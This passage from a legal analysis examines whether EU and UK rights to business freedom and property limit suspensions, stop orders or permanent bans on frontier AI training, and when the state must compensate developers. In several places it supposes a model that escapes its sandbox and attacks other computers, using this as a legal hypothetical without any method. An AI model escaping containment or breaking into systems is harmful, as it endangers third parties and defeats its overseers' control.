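Bank Melli Iran, a state-owned Iranian bank, had a branch in Germany and bought telecommunications services from Telekom Deutschland. Telekom ended the contracts in 2018, after the United States brought back sanctions against companies that dealt with certain Iranian businesses. EU law forbids European companies to comply with those sanctions without an exemption from the Commission, so a German court could declare the termination void. Keeping the bank as a customer was a real risk for Telekom, because its corporate group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

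The Court of Justice held in *Bank Melli Iran* (2021) that voiding the termination would limit Telekom's freedom to conduct a business but would not affect the essence of that freedom. The German judges had to weigh the aims of the EU rule against the probability and size of Telekom's losses. Telekom's apparent failure to ask the Commission for an exemption was also relevant. According to the Court's *Press Release No 227/21* (2021), the rule's prohibition cannot cause a company "disproportionate economic loss".

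The same reasoning suggests that an authority should consider how a halt would affect individual companies, as well as its total costs and benefits. A suspension that costs the industry little on average may ruin one company. Legislators cannot examine every developer's accounts before they act, but they can provide a procedure for exceptional cases.

An exemption for hardship alone would defeat the purpose of the halt, because a developer's lack of money does not make its training run safer. Under that procedure, the authority could instead let the developer continue in a secure facility or help it financially while it waits. A developer that ignored such a procedure would weaken its own case, as Telekom did.

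### The ban on RT France

None of these three cases involved an order to stop a company's main activity immediately. The closest European precedent for such an order is *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022), a General Court judgment about a French television channel funded almost entirely by the Russian state.

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council prohibited anyone from broadcasting RT France's content in the EU. The ban ran until 31 July and the Council could renew it. RT France challenged the ban in the General Court, arguing that the measure stopped its staff from working and would soon force the company into liquidation. The court used an expedited procedure and dismissed the case on 27 July, four days before the ban was due to expire.

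The General Court found that the ban clearly limited the freedom to conduct a business. But it held that the essence of the freedom was intact because the ban was "temporary and reversible". RT France could also still do research and interviews in the EU, and produce programmes there to sell for broadcast elsewhere. The court rejected the company's argument that it risked liquidation, because it had produced no evidence of an imminent risk and its owner was funded from the Russian state budget. The court accepted that goals as important as peace and security can justify even considerable harm to some businesses.

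A government defending a 90-day suspension could use almost all of this reasoning. The developer would answer that the Council had much better evidence. The judges could examine the harmful activity in articles and broadcasts that RT France had already published, whereas the danger of a training run lies mostly in the future. The Council also has broad discretion over foreign policy sanctions, and a court might give an AI regulator less. An order stopping one developer after its model has broken into someone else's computers is closer to the facts of RT France than a general suspension based on forecasts.

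Time limits also need scrutiny. The General Court accepted that the ban was temporary partly because the Council could prolong it only while both the aggression against Ukraine and the propaganda by Russia and its media continued. RT France's president, Xenia Fedorova, still called it a "general ban with an uncertain term", according to BusinessLIVE (2022). Her criticism had some merit, because in July 2026, more than four years after the ban began, the Court of Justice held that it also applies to websites that are free to use, as Kostaki (2026) reported for the Cyprus News Agency.

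A 90-day suspension renewed seven times lasts 720 days, or nearly two years. The General Court did not have to decide when a renewable ban stops being temporary. An authority would be legally safer tying each renewal to conditions that developers can meet, such as an outside inspection of their sandboxes, than promising to end the suspension once AI is safe.

### Whether a company has lost the core of the right

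Suppose a company earns €3 billion a year from models it has already released. A temporary general suspension does not affect that income, and the company can keep improving its products with smaller training runs. Under *Sky Österreich* and *RT France*, it has clearly kept the core of its freedom to conduct a business. The same is true if a single-developer stop order halts one of its runs.

A permanent ban is harder to assess. The company may still sell its old models, but it will gradually lose customers if newer foreign models are available in Europe. Whether the essence of its business freedom survives depends on how broadly a court describes its business. In *RT France* the judges took a broad view, and counted research and interviews as business that remained open to a broadcaster. In *AGET Iraklis* the Court asked a narrower question, whether the law entirely excluded collective dismissals.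 A permanent ban does entirely exclude frontier development, but on the broad description the company's business is selling AI, which it can continue to do. Most judges would probably prefer the broad description here, because on the narrow one almost any ban on a product would destroy the essence of somebody's business freedom.

A start-up that only trains frontier models might have €90 million in the bank, no income, and costs of €25 million a month, including €20 million for rented chips. A 90-day suspension would cost it about €75 million and leave it with €15 million, so it could not survive a renewal. If its contract let it return the chips, the suspension would cost only €15 million, and the start-up could wait for more than a year.

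The suspension would remain legally reversible even if the company went bankrupt, but lifting it would then not help the company. *RT France* leaves some room for this argument because the General Court rejected the liquidation claim for lack of proof, not for irrelevance. The start-up would need to show the judges its bank balance and chip contract, and explain why its investors would not help. Even then, the court might treat the threat of bankruptcy as a reason to find the order disproportionate for this company, as *Bank Melli Iran* suggests, rather than as a loss of the core of its freedom to conduct a business.

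The start-up's argument about essence is strongest against a permanent ban, which would end its only activity for good. The authority would reply that business freedom guarantees the chance to run a business, not that any particular business will stay legal. When the EU banned asbestos, companies that made nothing else had to change trade or close. The start-up's engineers could still build smaller models. If judges accept this reply, however, hardly any company could show that a measure violated the essence of the right, and protecting that essence would mean very little. The Court of Justice has not settled the point.

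### A weak right or a real limit

Scholars disagree about how much Article 16 should constrain governments. O'Connor (2024), in *Business Freedoms and Fundamental Rights in European Union Law*, argues against treating it as a self-standing economic freedom. He would interpret it together with the Charter's other rights, the general principles of EU law, and legislation, and he argues that business freedom has its own social dimension. On this approach, a company cannot simply invoke its freedom against a law that protects other people, because their protection helps determine how far that freedom extends.

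Critics of Article 16 worry about deregulation. The preface to O'Connor's book notes that some scholars regard the article as a reasonable codification of older case law, while others see a disruptive provision with neoliberal effects. Advocate General Nils Wahl gave the critics some grounds for concern in the *Opinion of Advocate General Wahl* (2016) on the Greek cement case. He began from the premise that the EU has a free market economy, in which companies must have the "freedom to conduct their business as they see fit". *Freedom to conduct a business and EU labour law* criticises that premise and argues that the place of labour law itself was at stake.

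The judgment that most strongly favours business is *Alemo-Herron* (2013), about a private company that had taken over a London council's leisure services. British law could bind the company to pay rises agreed later in a negotiating body it was not allowed to join. The Court held that this reduced the company's freedom of contract so seriously that it was liable to affect the essence of its freedom to conduct a business.

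Neves (2023), in *The freedom to conduct a business as a driver for AI governance*, applies the stronger view to AI. She denies that Article 16 is a "diminished or functionalised right". She argues that companies can be powerful but are still subject to public power, so they need rights against arbitrary decisions as people do, and that protecting them encourages innovation that benefits the public. She accepts that the risks of AI can justify regulation, but not that urgency alone is a sufficient reason. Neves and Ferreira Gomes (2023), in *Winter is Coming*, add that every right has limits, so the limits on business freedom do not make it inferior to other rights.

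Neves was writing about the future AI Act, which mostly regulates how companies build and sell their systems, and a halt would restrict those companies far more. Her point about urgency is sound and compatible with *RT France*, where the Council acted within days but had a war and a file of broadcasts to justify doing so. However, the case law gives more support to the sceptics on the strength of the right. The Court has repeatedly held that business freedom leaves room for wide regulation, and it usually finds that the essence of the right is intact. It did find a breach of Article 16 in *Commission v Hungary*, but that case involved no real danger to weigh against the freedom.

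Article 16 is therefore unlikely to prevent the EU or a member state from halting frontier training for a serious reason. It is more likely to invalidate an order that has vague triggers or no end date, or that ruins a particular company when a milder measure would have worked.

### Developers in the United Kingdom

The Convention has no equivalent of Article 16, so a developer in the United Kingdom has to present its losses as an interference with property. This is fairly easy for chips and model weights but much harder for profits from a model it has not yet trained, because the Convention generally protects existing possessions, not future income.

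The argument about vagueness still partly applies under the Convention, which requires any interference with property to have a basis in law precise enough for people to foresee how it may affect them. A British developer could therefore object that it could not foresee when a minister might stop its work.

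## Property, and when the state must pay for a halt

A developer that cannot get a halting order lifted may still be able to claim compensation. The right to property is the best basis for such a claim, because a restriction with a legitimate purpose can be unlawful if the state makes the owner bear the whole cost. This right matters most to developers in the United Kingdom, who cannot rely on the Charter.

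### The two articles and the three rules

Article 17 of the Charter protects the right to own, use, dispose of and bequeath lawfully acquired possessions, and adds that "Intellectual property shall be protected." An authority may take possessions only in the public interest and under conditions set by law, and it must pay fair compensation in good time. It may also regulate their use as far as the general interest requires, but the article does not mention compensation for such regulation.

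Article 1 of the first Protocol to the Convention entitles every natural or legal person to "the peaceful enjoyment of his possessions". It sets similar conditions for taking property and controlling its use, but does not expressly promise compensation. It does refer to the general principles of international law. The Strasbourg court has held that these principles protect only foreign owners, so an American developer in London could invoke them but a British one could not.

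Courts treat the two articles as much the same right, despite their different wording. In a dispute over a power station, the appeal court in The Hague discussed only the Protocol because it considered that Article 17 has the same content (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025).

Courts apply the Protocol through three rules from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982). In 1956 the Swedish government gave Stockholm a permit to expropriate the Sporrong estate's building. The city never used the permit, but it stayed in force for 23 years, and the estate could not build on the site for 25 years. Another owner, Mrs Lönnroth, was subject to a permit for eight years and a building ban for twelve.

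The first rule is the general principle that owners may enjoy their possessions in peace. The second covers deprivation, where the state takes property away, and the third covers control of use, where the state restricts how owners use it. The court treated the building bans as control of use, but assessed the permits under the general rule because the city had not yet taken anything.

Whichever rule applies, the state must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's. Sweden failed to do this because the owners could neither ask for a shorter period nor claim compensation. It later had to pay 800,000 kronor to the estate and 200,000 to Lönnroth, according to Lexploria. An authority that kept renewing a 90-day suspension for years could fail the same test, unless it let developers ask for the suspension to be lifted early or apply for compensation.

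### What a developer owns

Possessions can be intangible. Patents, company shares, internet domain names and licences to serve alcohol have all qualified, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), a summary of case law that the court's registry prepares for lawyers. The owner's interest must have economic value and a sufficient basis in national law. A hope of acquiring something is not enough, but a "legitimate expectation" can be, provided it rests on a legal provision or a legal act, such as a court decision or planning permission.

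*Anheuser-Busch v Portugal* (2007) shows how early this protection can begin. Anheuser-Busch, an American brewer, applied in 1981 to register "Budweiser" as a trade mark in Portugal. A Czech brewery objected, and the Portuguese courts eventually ruled in its favour. The Strasbourg court accepted that even the application was a possession, because it had financial value and gave the company certain legal rights. Anheuser-Busch still lost, because the Portuguese courts had only settled a dispute between two companies and had not acted arbitrarily. By analogy, a half-trained model can be a possession even though the developer cannot yet sell it as a finished product.

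In *Tre Traktörer v Sweden* (1989), the authorities withdrew a restaurant's licence to serve alcohol after finding irregularities in its accounts, and the restaurant closed. The court held that the economic interests in running the restaurant were possessions, and that the licence was one of the main conditions for running it. A developer's existing business therefore has some protection beyond the value of its equipment.

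| Asset | Is it a possession? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres that the developer owns | Yes | They are ordinary physical property |
| Rented chips | Yes, but the cloud company owns them | The developer has only its rights under the rental contract |
| Model weights | Very probably | They have economic value, and the developer controls them |
| Source code | Yes | Copyright protects it |
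| Trade secrets | Probably | They have value, though EU law gives no exclusive right to the information |
| A permit already granted | Yes, until the authority revokes it | The business depends on it |
| Signed contracts with customers | Yes, for sums already earned or legally enforceable | The developer has a claim, not just a hope |
| Existing customers and goodwill | Probably | The developer built them up by its own work |
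| Profits from a model not yet trained | No | Nobody owes the developer this money |

No European court has decided which legal category model weights fall into. Copyright is a doubtful basis for protecting them, because EU law protects an author's own intellectual creation and training software sets the weights. Trade secret law fits better, as long as the developer keeps the weights confidential. But the European Court of Human Rights does not rely on national classifications to decide what counts as property, and it would be odd for it to protect a domain name but not a file that cost hundreds of millions of euros to produce and earns money.

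AI developers can rely less on permits than the Swedish restaurant could. Training a model in the EU does not generally require a licence, so there is usually none to revoke. A developer may need permission to build a data centre, but a refusal does not deprive it of property if it had no right to the permit. In 2023, the Strasbourg court held that two Lithuanian companies had no legitimate expectation of a data-centre permit that the authorities had refused on national security grounds.

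The exclusion of future income matters most in practice. The Convention protects income only once a company has earned it or can legally enforce a claim to it, so it does not protect the €2 billion a company may expect from its next model, even if investors have valued its shares on that basis. Goodwill is a difficult case because its value depends largely on expected profits. A developer should claim for customers who have left rather than for those a better model would have attracted.

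### Taking property or controlling its use

If an order deprives an owner of property, the state normally has to pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. The European Court of Human Rights accepts no payment at all only in exceptional circumstances, such as German reunification. If the order only controls the use of property, the lack of compensation is one factor in deciding whether the order strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights, and does not by itself make the order unlawful.

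A temporary general suspension is almost certainly control of use, because the developer keeps its chips and weights and may rent out spare capacity. Even in *Tre Traktörer*, where the restaurant had to close, the court found no deprivation, because the company still had its lease and equipment and could sell them. The court also found the measure proportionate.

A single-developer stop order is also control of use, although it restricts the weights more than the chips. The developer is barred from using the new model at all, and an unused model soon loses its value as competitors release better ones. After two or three years, the developer could argue that the order has become a de facto expropriation, which leaves legal title intact but has the effect of a taking. The Strasbourg court found such an expropriation in 1993, after the Greek navy had built a base on private land and left the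 owners unable to enter, sell or mortgage the land.

Findings of de facto expropriation are rare, and the test is demanding. Under the Dutch Supreme Court's version, which Gerechtshof Den Haag applied, a measure that ends a business is not a de facto expropriation if the owner keeps some economic interest in its assets or a meaningful way to use them. Chips easily meet that condition because they can run other software and be sold. The court would look at the whole business, so a developer with valuable chips could hardly claim that the state had expropriated it by making one set of weights useless.

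A permanent ban with forfeiture both controls the use of chips and data centres and takes them from their owner. The Strasbourg court generally treats confiscation after an offence as control of use too. A convicted developer therefore has no automatic claim to payment for its own chips and weights, although the confiscation must still be proportionate.

Innocent owners have much stronger protection. The Strasbourg court treats permanent confiscation of a third party's property as deprivation, for example when a trafficker hid drugs in a transport company's lorry. The Court of Justice went further in 2021, in a Bulgarian case about a lorry driver who smuggled ancient coins. It held that Article 17 does not allow the state to confiscate a vehicle from an owner who acted in good faith.

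This matters for AI because many developers rent their chips, and the forfeiture clause in ControlAI's draft makes no exception for hardware the developer doesn't own. A cloud company would have a good case for getting its chips back if it honestly believed its customer was running a medical model, but not if it had helped to plan the training run.

The authority can usually erase the weights and return the machines. In *Pendov v Bulgaria* (2020), police kept a man's server for seven and a half months while they investigated other people. The Strasbourg court found a violation, partly because the police could have copied the relevant data and returned the server.

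Mandatory forfeiture is vulnerable to legal challenge even when the owner is guilty, because judges cannot consider how serious the offence was. In *Yaylalı v Serbia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights criticised the automatic penalty for a traveller who lost gold jewellery he had not declared at customs. The same problem arose in *Veneto Banca v Italy* (26 November 2026). The court's *Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* page says that the confiscation in that case exceeded a bank's profit from insider dealing and that Italian courts could not assess whether it was proportionate. A law that let judges spare general-purpose chips and destroy only the dangerous model would be much safer from challenge.

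### Losses that owners have had to bear

Authorities have even ordered the destruction of property without paying for it. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), EU rules required two Scottish fish farms to destroy stock after outbreaks of contagious diseases, and the British government refused compensation. The Court of Justice found no breach of the right to property, even if the farmers were not to blame for the outbreaks. The measures were urgent, diseased fish were worth little, and anyone who farms animals accepts the risk of disease. The farms could also restock and continue.

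A model that has broken out of its sandbox and attacked other computers is a bit like an infected fish, because it is dangerous in itself and its developer can train another, as a fish farmer can restock. The comparison does not extend to a permanent ban, under which the developer may never train a replacement. It is also weak if a law orders the destruction of every frontier model without a finding that any particular model is dangerous.

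The state has a stronger case for refusing compensation when the owner is at fault. In 2019 the Strasbourg court accepted that a company would get nothing for cattle that Belgium had slaughtered because of brucellosis, since the company had broken animal health rules several times. The court classified the slaughter as control of use. A developer that ignored warnings about its sandbox would face the same argument.

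A ban on a previously legal product can also leave a business with large losses. After a man murdered sixteen children and their teacher in Dunblane in 1996, Parliament banned almost all private handguns in Great Britain. The government paid owners and dealers for the guns and equipment they handed in, but not for lost business. A dealer complained to the Strasbourg court in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) v United Kingdom* (2000). It held that the claim for lost future income fell outside the Protocol. The court treated the ban as a control on the use of property, found it proportionate and declared the case inadmissible.

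The handgun scheme is a useful model for a government that wants to ban frontier AI development. Such a government could pay for specialised equipment that has no other lawful use, and refuse to pay for developers' expected profits. But the scheme does not show that a ban without any payment would have been lawful, because owners did receive payment for their guns.

Litigation over business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic is the best guide to whether the state must pay for a short general suspension. A hotel and restaurant owner in Brandenburg asked for compensation after the state closed his restaurant to guests for about six and a half weeks in spring 2020. The German Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim in March 2022. The law on infectious diseases compensated certain individuals whom the authorities had isolated or barred from work, but not everyone affected by a general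 closure. Judges could not create such a large compensation scheme themselves.

In 2023, the same court ruled against a hairdresser whose salon had closed for six weeks. It considered the closure proportionate without compensation, taking into account the emergency aid the state had paid. A 90-day suspension is about twice as long, but whereas a closed salon earns nothing, a large developer would keep most of its income.

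Losses can also appear long after a restriction has ended. In 2008 Ireland temporarily banned fishing for mussel seed in a protected harbour. Mussels take about two years to grow, so O'Sullivan McCarthy, a mussel-farming company, suffered its loss in 2010. In 2018 the Strasbourg court found no breach of the right to property. A developer whose new model is delayed by a suspension would likewise find it hard to recover the sales it might have made.

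States sometimes lose these cases even when they only controlled the use of property. Hungary gave a state company a monopoly on distributing school textbooks and paid nothing to the private distributors it displaced. In *Könyv-Tár v Hungary* (2018), the Strasbourg court found that the distributors had borne an excessive burden. Nobody had suggested that their textbooks were dangerous. A halting order that transferred frontier model development to a state laboratory would be open to the same objection.

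### The German nuclear phase-out

Germany's nuclear phase-out led to the largest payment in any of these cases. In 2002 Parliament gave each reactor an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on an operating life of about 32 years. In late 2010 a new government extended operating lives by an average of twelve years. After an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011, Parliament cancelled the extension that summer and set fixed closing dates for all seventeen reactors, eight of which immediately lost their right to operate.

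Energy companies including E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the closing dates in the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on 6 December 2016. It held that the dates were not an expropriation, because under the German constitution the state expropriates only if it acquires the property for itself or someone else. The dates did restrict the use of property, but the court accepted most of that restriction and gave Parliament particularly wide latitude because nuclear power is a high-risk technology.

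Parliament had nevertheless gone too far on two points. First, some companies could not use up their 2002 allowances before the fixed closing dates. Those allowances deserved special protection because Parliament had granted them to make the first phase-out fair, and competitors could use theirs in full. Second, some companies had invested in their reactors between October 2010, when Parliament voted for the extension, and March 2011. They had relied on a law that encouraged them to invest, so when Parliament reversed it after a few months, it had to compensate them in some form for the wasted spending.

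The companies got no compensation for the extra twelve years themselves, because Parliament had granted those years as a policy choice and not in return for anything. Parliament could choose how to remedy the two defects, for example by extending some operating periods or by paying. Its first attempt never took effect, and in 2020 the court told it to try again. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and RWE €880 million.

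A developer could use this judgment if the state had first encouraged a specific investment. Suppose a government grants a company legal permission to train frontier models in a new data centre for ten years, and the company buys chips because of it. If the government bans training six months later, the company's strongest claim to compensation would be for the money it spent in those six months. A minister's speech welcoming AI investment would not be enough, because the Strasbourg court does not recognise a legitimate expectation based on political statements alone.

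### The Dutch coal ban

The Netherlands passed a law in December 2019 that banned coal for generating electricity and provided no financial compensation. RWE and Uniper owned two coal plants that had opened in 2015 and 2016. According to DutchNews.nl (2022), RWE claimed €1.4 billion and Uniper €1 billion, because they had expected to burn coal for about 40 years. The law let them burn it for about the first 15 years.

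The district court in The Hague rejected their claims on 30 November 2022. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that the court found the owners could have foreseen a ban, and that RWE responded that interfering with its property without compensation was "not acceptable". In answers to parliament published on the official site Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government denied that fear of lawsuits had slowed any of its policies and said the ruling showed that its climate policy had been consistent.

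Both companies had also started international arbitration against the Netherlands. A minister told parliament in October 2023 that those proceedings had ended and only the appeals in The Hague remained (Officiële Bekendmakingen). On 24 June 2025 the appeal court ruled against Uniper (Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025)) and against RWE in a separate judgment on an older plant called Amer.

The Amer judgment shows how a court assesses such a claim. The power plant opened in 1993, and RWE acquired it in 2009. It gradually switched from coal to biomass, such as wood, with €2.3 billion of state support, and ran entirely on biomass by the time the coal ban applied to it in January 2025. RWE argued that the plant would become worthless in 2027, when the biomass subsidy was due to end, and originally claimed €62 million.

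The Hague Court of Appeal held that the law was a control of use. In its view, the law only prevented a profitable biomass plant from switching back to coal, and if the plant closed in 2027, the main cause would be the end of the subsidy. Even on RWE's worst-case assumption, the interference was of medium severity at most, since the plant had run for decades and its technical life would end in 2033 anyway.

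The court then looked at when the ban started, how effective it was, and what RWE could have foreseen when it bought the plant. RWE argued that foreseeability should count against an owner only if the restriction was already in the law or a time-limited permit had run out. RWE had to prove the facts behind its claim, because the court saw no reason to shift the usual burden of proof to the state.

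RWE quoted a minister who had told parliament that the transition periods were compensation in kind. He added that a plant with no alternative use would face a closure law, which would "in a certain sense" be expropriation. The judges gave his remarks little weight because he made them in a political debate, without a legal analysis of the Amer plant.

### Promises and time to adjust

Expectations and transition time explain much of the difference between the German and Dutch results. The German Parliament had given companies specific allowances and then a reason to invest, but it withdrew that reason within months. The Dutch Parliament had made no comparable promise, and it gave the owners between five and ten years to adapt. Both courts accepted that a state may end a lawful industry and refused to guarantee a plant's full working life.

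The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *Fredin v. Sweden (No. 1)* (1991). The owner of a gravel pit lost his permit without compensation, but the law had already allowed this for several years when he began to invest. The court found no breach of his right to property.

AI developers have had plenty of warning. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. After von der Leyen's speech of September 2026, a company that buys chips in Europe can hardly claim to be unaware of the idea of pacing. But general talk of regulation is less specific than a law like the one in *Fredin*. A court would probably give more protection to chips bought in 2023 than to chips bought after a bill to restrict training was introduced.

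Developers have a better argument about time, because a halt justified by an urgent danger takes effect at once and cannot offer the years that coal plants received. The lack of a transition period hardly matters for a 90-day suspension, but a government that imposed a permanent ban overnight would be wise to provide some substitute for one, such as letting developers use the chips for other work, helping them sell the chips or paying part of the loss. Chips lose their value within a few years, so a developer needs much less time to recover its investment than the owner of a power station.

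### Claims when the halt itself is lawful

A developer that accepts the EU acted lawfully may still ask it to share the cost. *FIAMM* (2008) makes such a claim very difficult. After the EU lost a World Trade Organization dispute about bananas, the United States retaliated with duties on unrelated European goods. The American duty on the products of FIAMM, an Italian battery manufacturer, rose from 3.5% to 100%, and the company sued the EU for damages.

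The Court of Justice held that EU law, as it stood, did not make the EU liable for lawful legislation. If such liability were ever recognised, a claimant would at least have to prove that the legislation caused actual damage and that the damage was unusual and special. Damage is unusual if it exceeds the normal risks of the trade, and special if it affects some companies much more than others. Damage from a suspension that applied equally to every large developer would probably not be special.

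The judgment left open the possibility that the EU might be liable for legislation that impairs the very substance of the right to property in a disproportionate and intolerable way, perhaps precisely because the legislation provides no compensation. Such legislation would be unlawful, so the developer should challenge the missing compensation as a breach of Article 17 instead of asking for payment for a lawful act. The developer would also have to show that the breach was sufficiently serious.

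French law allows compensation more readily for purely national measures. In *La Fleurette* (1938), the Conseil d'État awarded compensation to a company that had to stop making a cream substitute because Parliament wanted to protect the dairy industry. Very few companies bore the loss, which benefited others, and the product was not dangerous to health. A French AI developer could cite this case if Parliament halted its work to protect rival companies, but the case would help much less against a ban on a dangerous technology.

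### The cost of 90 idle days

Suppose a developer owns €10 billion worth of chips and writes off their cost evenly over five years. That is €2 billion a year, so if a suspension leaves all the chips idle for 90 days, the loss is €2 billion × 90/365, or about €493 million. The developer still has the chips afterwards, but they are 90 days closer to being obsolete.

Most developers would lose less than that. If 60% of the chips' capacity can be used to run existing models for customers, only 40% is idle and the loss falls to about €197 million. The developer must also try to limit its loss, so a court would ask whether it could have rented the remaining capacity to a hospital or a weather service. Chips are much easier to put to other uses than roadside billboards, which the Strasbourg court has described as unsuitable for any other business.

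A court would probably award none of the €493 million for a first, justified suspension that applied to everyone. The state would have controlled the use of the chips for a short time without taking any property, and the developer's business would still have earned money. The most likely exceptions are cases where a developer bought chips in reliance on a specific legal commitment, or where the suspension would ruin a small company but its competitors could easily bear it.

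Each renewal strengthens the developer's claim. If a suspension were renewed seven times and lasted 720 days, fully idle chips would lose about €3.9 billion, or two-fifths of their purchase price. The developer could rely on *Sporrong* if the authority had offered neither early release nor a hardship procedure. A court that found a breach would most likely start from the idle chips' loss in value and any unavoidable rental costs. It would leave out profits from models the developer never trained.

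Forfeiture changes the calculation because the owner does not get the chips back. After two years, their book value would still be €6 billion. A convicted developer would probably receive nothing for them, unless the confiscation was disproportionate to the offence. An innocent cloud company could demand the chips back or their market value, which might be well below €6 billion if a permanent ban had just put thousands of other chips up for sale.

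The weights would be harder to value. If training had used 50,000 chips for 60 days at €2 per chip per hour, computing alone would have cost €144 million, and a court could start from that figure. The state would argue that weights nobody may lawfully use are worth nothing, like the diseased fish in *Booker*. The developer would reply that the ban destroyed the weights' value, and that a state cannot avoid paying for property by making it illegal to use. No European court has had to choose between these arguments for a trained model.

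## How courts judge precautionary bans when the science is uncertain

Paying compensation makes a halting order easier to defend, but the authority still has to show a good enough reason for stopping the work. This is difficult when experts disagree about the size of the danger. European courts have dealt with similar disagreements over beef, antibiotics, pesticides and COVID-19. They usually let authorities act before scientists agreed, provided the authorities had some evidence and had examined it properly.

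### The questions in Article 52(1)

Article 52(1) of the Charter sets four conditions for limiting a right. The first is that the limit must have a basis in a law that itself defines how far the limit extends. When Poland challenged EU copyright rules that pushed large online platforms to filter uploads, the Court of Justice held in 2022 that such a law may be worded openly enough to adapt to changing circumstances. A law on frontier training could therefore let the authority adjust the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, as long as developers can find out in advance whether a run exceeds it.

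The legislature must also authorize serious interferences with rights. In 2012 the Court annulled rules on sea border patrols that the Council had adopted to supplement the EU's border code. The rules let border guards stop and search ships and detain people on board, and the Court held that only the EU legislature could grant such powers. The Commission would face the same objection if it tried to use an implementing regulation to create a power to halt AI training.

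The next condition protects the essence of the right. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of people's electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life. It did not weigh the law's security benefits against the harm, because no benefit can justify violating the essence of a right. A year earlier, it had found that requiring telecoms companies to store data about communications, such as who called whom and when, did not affect the essence, since the data did not reveal what people said.

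A court would probably treat research in a similar way. Stopping large training runs would postpone or prevent some experiments, but scientists could still investigate how AI works. A law that banned all study of frontier models, or discussion of the methods behind them, would come much closer to destroying the core of freedom of research.

The order must also genuinely serve a recognised aim, such as preventing deaths. The authority should define its aim carefully, because the court will test the order against it. If the aim is to keep models from escaping, a developer can offer a more secure data centre as an alternative. That alternative would not serve the aim of giving society time to prepare for much more capable AI.

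Courts consider proportionality last, and most cases depend on it. Judges always ask whether a measure is suitable, whether it is necessary, and whether its benefits justify the burdens it imposes, but how closely they check the authority's answers varies widely.

### Lenient and strict review

In 1988 the Council banned the use of certain hormones to fatten livestock. Fedesa, a federation of veterinary medicine manufacturers, and several companies objected that no scientific evidence justified the ban. In *Fedesa* (1990), the Court of Justice held that it could overturn such a policy choice only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim. It did not ask whether the ban was the best available policy.

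An authority can still lose under this lenient test if it cannot show that it considered all the relevant facts. In 2006 the Court annulled a new EU subsidy scheme for cotton on this ground, without saying that the scheme was bad policy. Spain had shown that the study the Council relied on left out some of the farmers' labour costs.

*Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) is the leading example of strict review. An EU directive required telecoms companies to keep data on everyone's calls, messages and locations for between six months and two years, for police to use against serious crime. The Court held that the legislature's latitude depends on the policy area, the nature of the right, the seriousness of the interference and its purpose. The directive interfered with the privacy of practically the whole European population, so the legislature had little latitude. The Court declared the directive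 invalid, partly because it covered people with no link to crime and did not require a court or independent body to approve access to the data.

For a halting order, the technical assessment, the reliance on forecasts and the aim of protecting life all favour lenient review. But freedom of research, if it covers the training run at all, is a stronger reason for close review than business freedom. The seriousness of the interference depends on the order.

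A temporary general suspension would probably get lenient review because it mainly affects companies' economic interests and ends unless the authority renews it. A permanent ban with forfeiture should get stricter review because scientists could go to prison and the destruction of a model cannot be undone. If an order stopped a single developer, the court might largely defer to the authority's forecasts but check the facts about that developer closely, as it did with the accusations against Kadi.

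The argument for strict review of a permanent ban is plausible but far from certain to succeed. The hormone ban in *Fedesa* had no end date either, and the Court still applied the lenient test. A developer should therefore prepare to win under that test by finding gaps in the authority's evidence rather than by arguing that another policy would have been better.

### Ten patients and a worldwide ban on British beef

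The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a serious risk before science has established whether the risk is real or how large it is. The Court of Justice first applied this reasoning to a major emergency in the dispute over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease.

On 20 March 1996 a committee advising the British government reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42. The committee had no direct evidence of a link with BSE but considered exposure to it the most likely explanation. Two days later an EU veterinary committee concluded that the available data did not prove that people could catch BSE. On 27 March the Commission banned the United Kingdom from exporting cattle, beef and beef products to any country.

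The British government challenged the ban directly in case C-180/96. The National Farmers' Union and several businesses challenged it in an English court, which referred the question to the European Court of Justice as case C-157/96. The Court rejected both challenges in 1998. It held that the EU institutions may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. It found that, given the urgency and the danger to life, the Commission had not acted in a manifestly inappropriate way by imposing a temporary ban until it had better scientific information. The ban on exports outside the EU was also lawful, because beef sent to other countries might otherwise have re-entered the EU.

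These judgments help a government that has a few well-documented incidents and a plausible explanation of how they could lead to something worse. But when the Commission acted, people were already dying of the new disease, and scientists disputed only its cause. An authority that halts AI development to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe has to justify a longer chain of inference.

The case also shows that a temporary ban can last for years. British farmers could not generally resume beef exports until August 1999, more than three years after the Commission acted.

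### An antibiotic in animal feed

Farmers used to add small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists worried that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people, so that related medicines would stop working. Denmark banned it in January 1998. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition then studied the Danish evidence and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council nevertheless withdrew the EU authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics that December.

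Pfizer, the only company that made virginiamycin, sued in the General Court (then the Court of First Instance). Pfizer argued that the Council had ignored its own experts and misapplied the precautionary principle. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims in *Pfizer* (2002), according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme.

Under the judgment, an authority does not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real. But the article *Precautionary Principle* quotes the court as saying that it may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The risk assessment has to estimate how probable and how serious the harm would be, though the estimate need not be a number. The authority may decide as a matter of policy how much risk society should accept, but it may not demand zero risk, because nobody can prove that an activity is completely safe.

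The court also distinguished a hazard, which is anything that could do harm, from a risk, which is the probability that it will. A model's ability to find security flaws is a hazard. To assess the risk, the authority would also have to consider who can use the model, whether it can reach the internet and how well its safeguards work.

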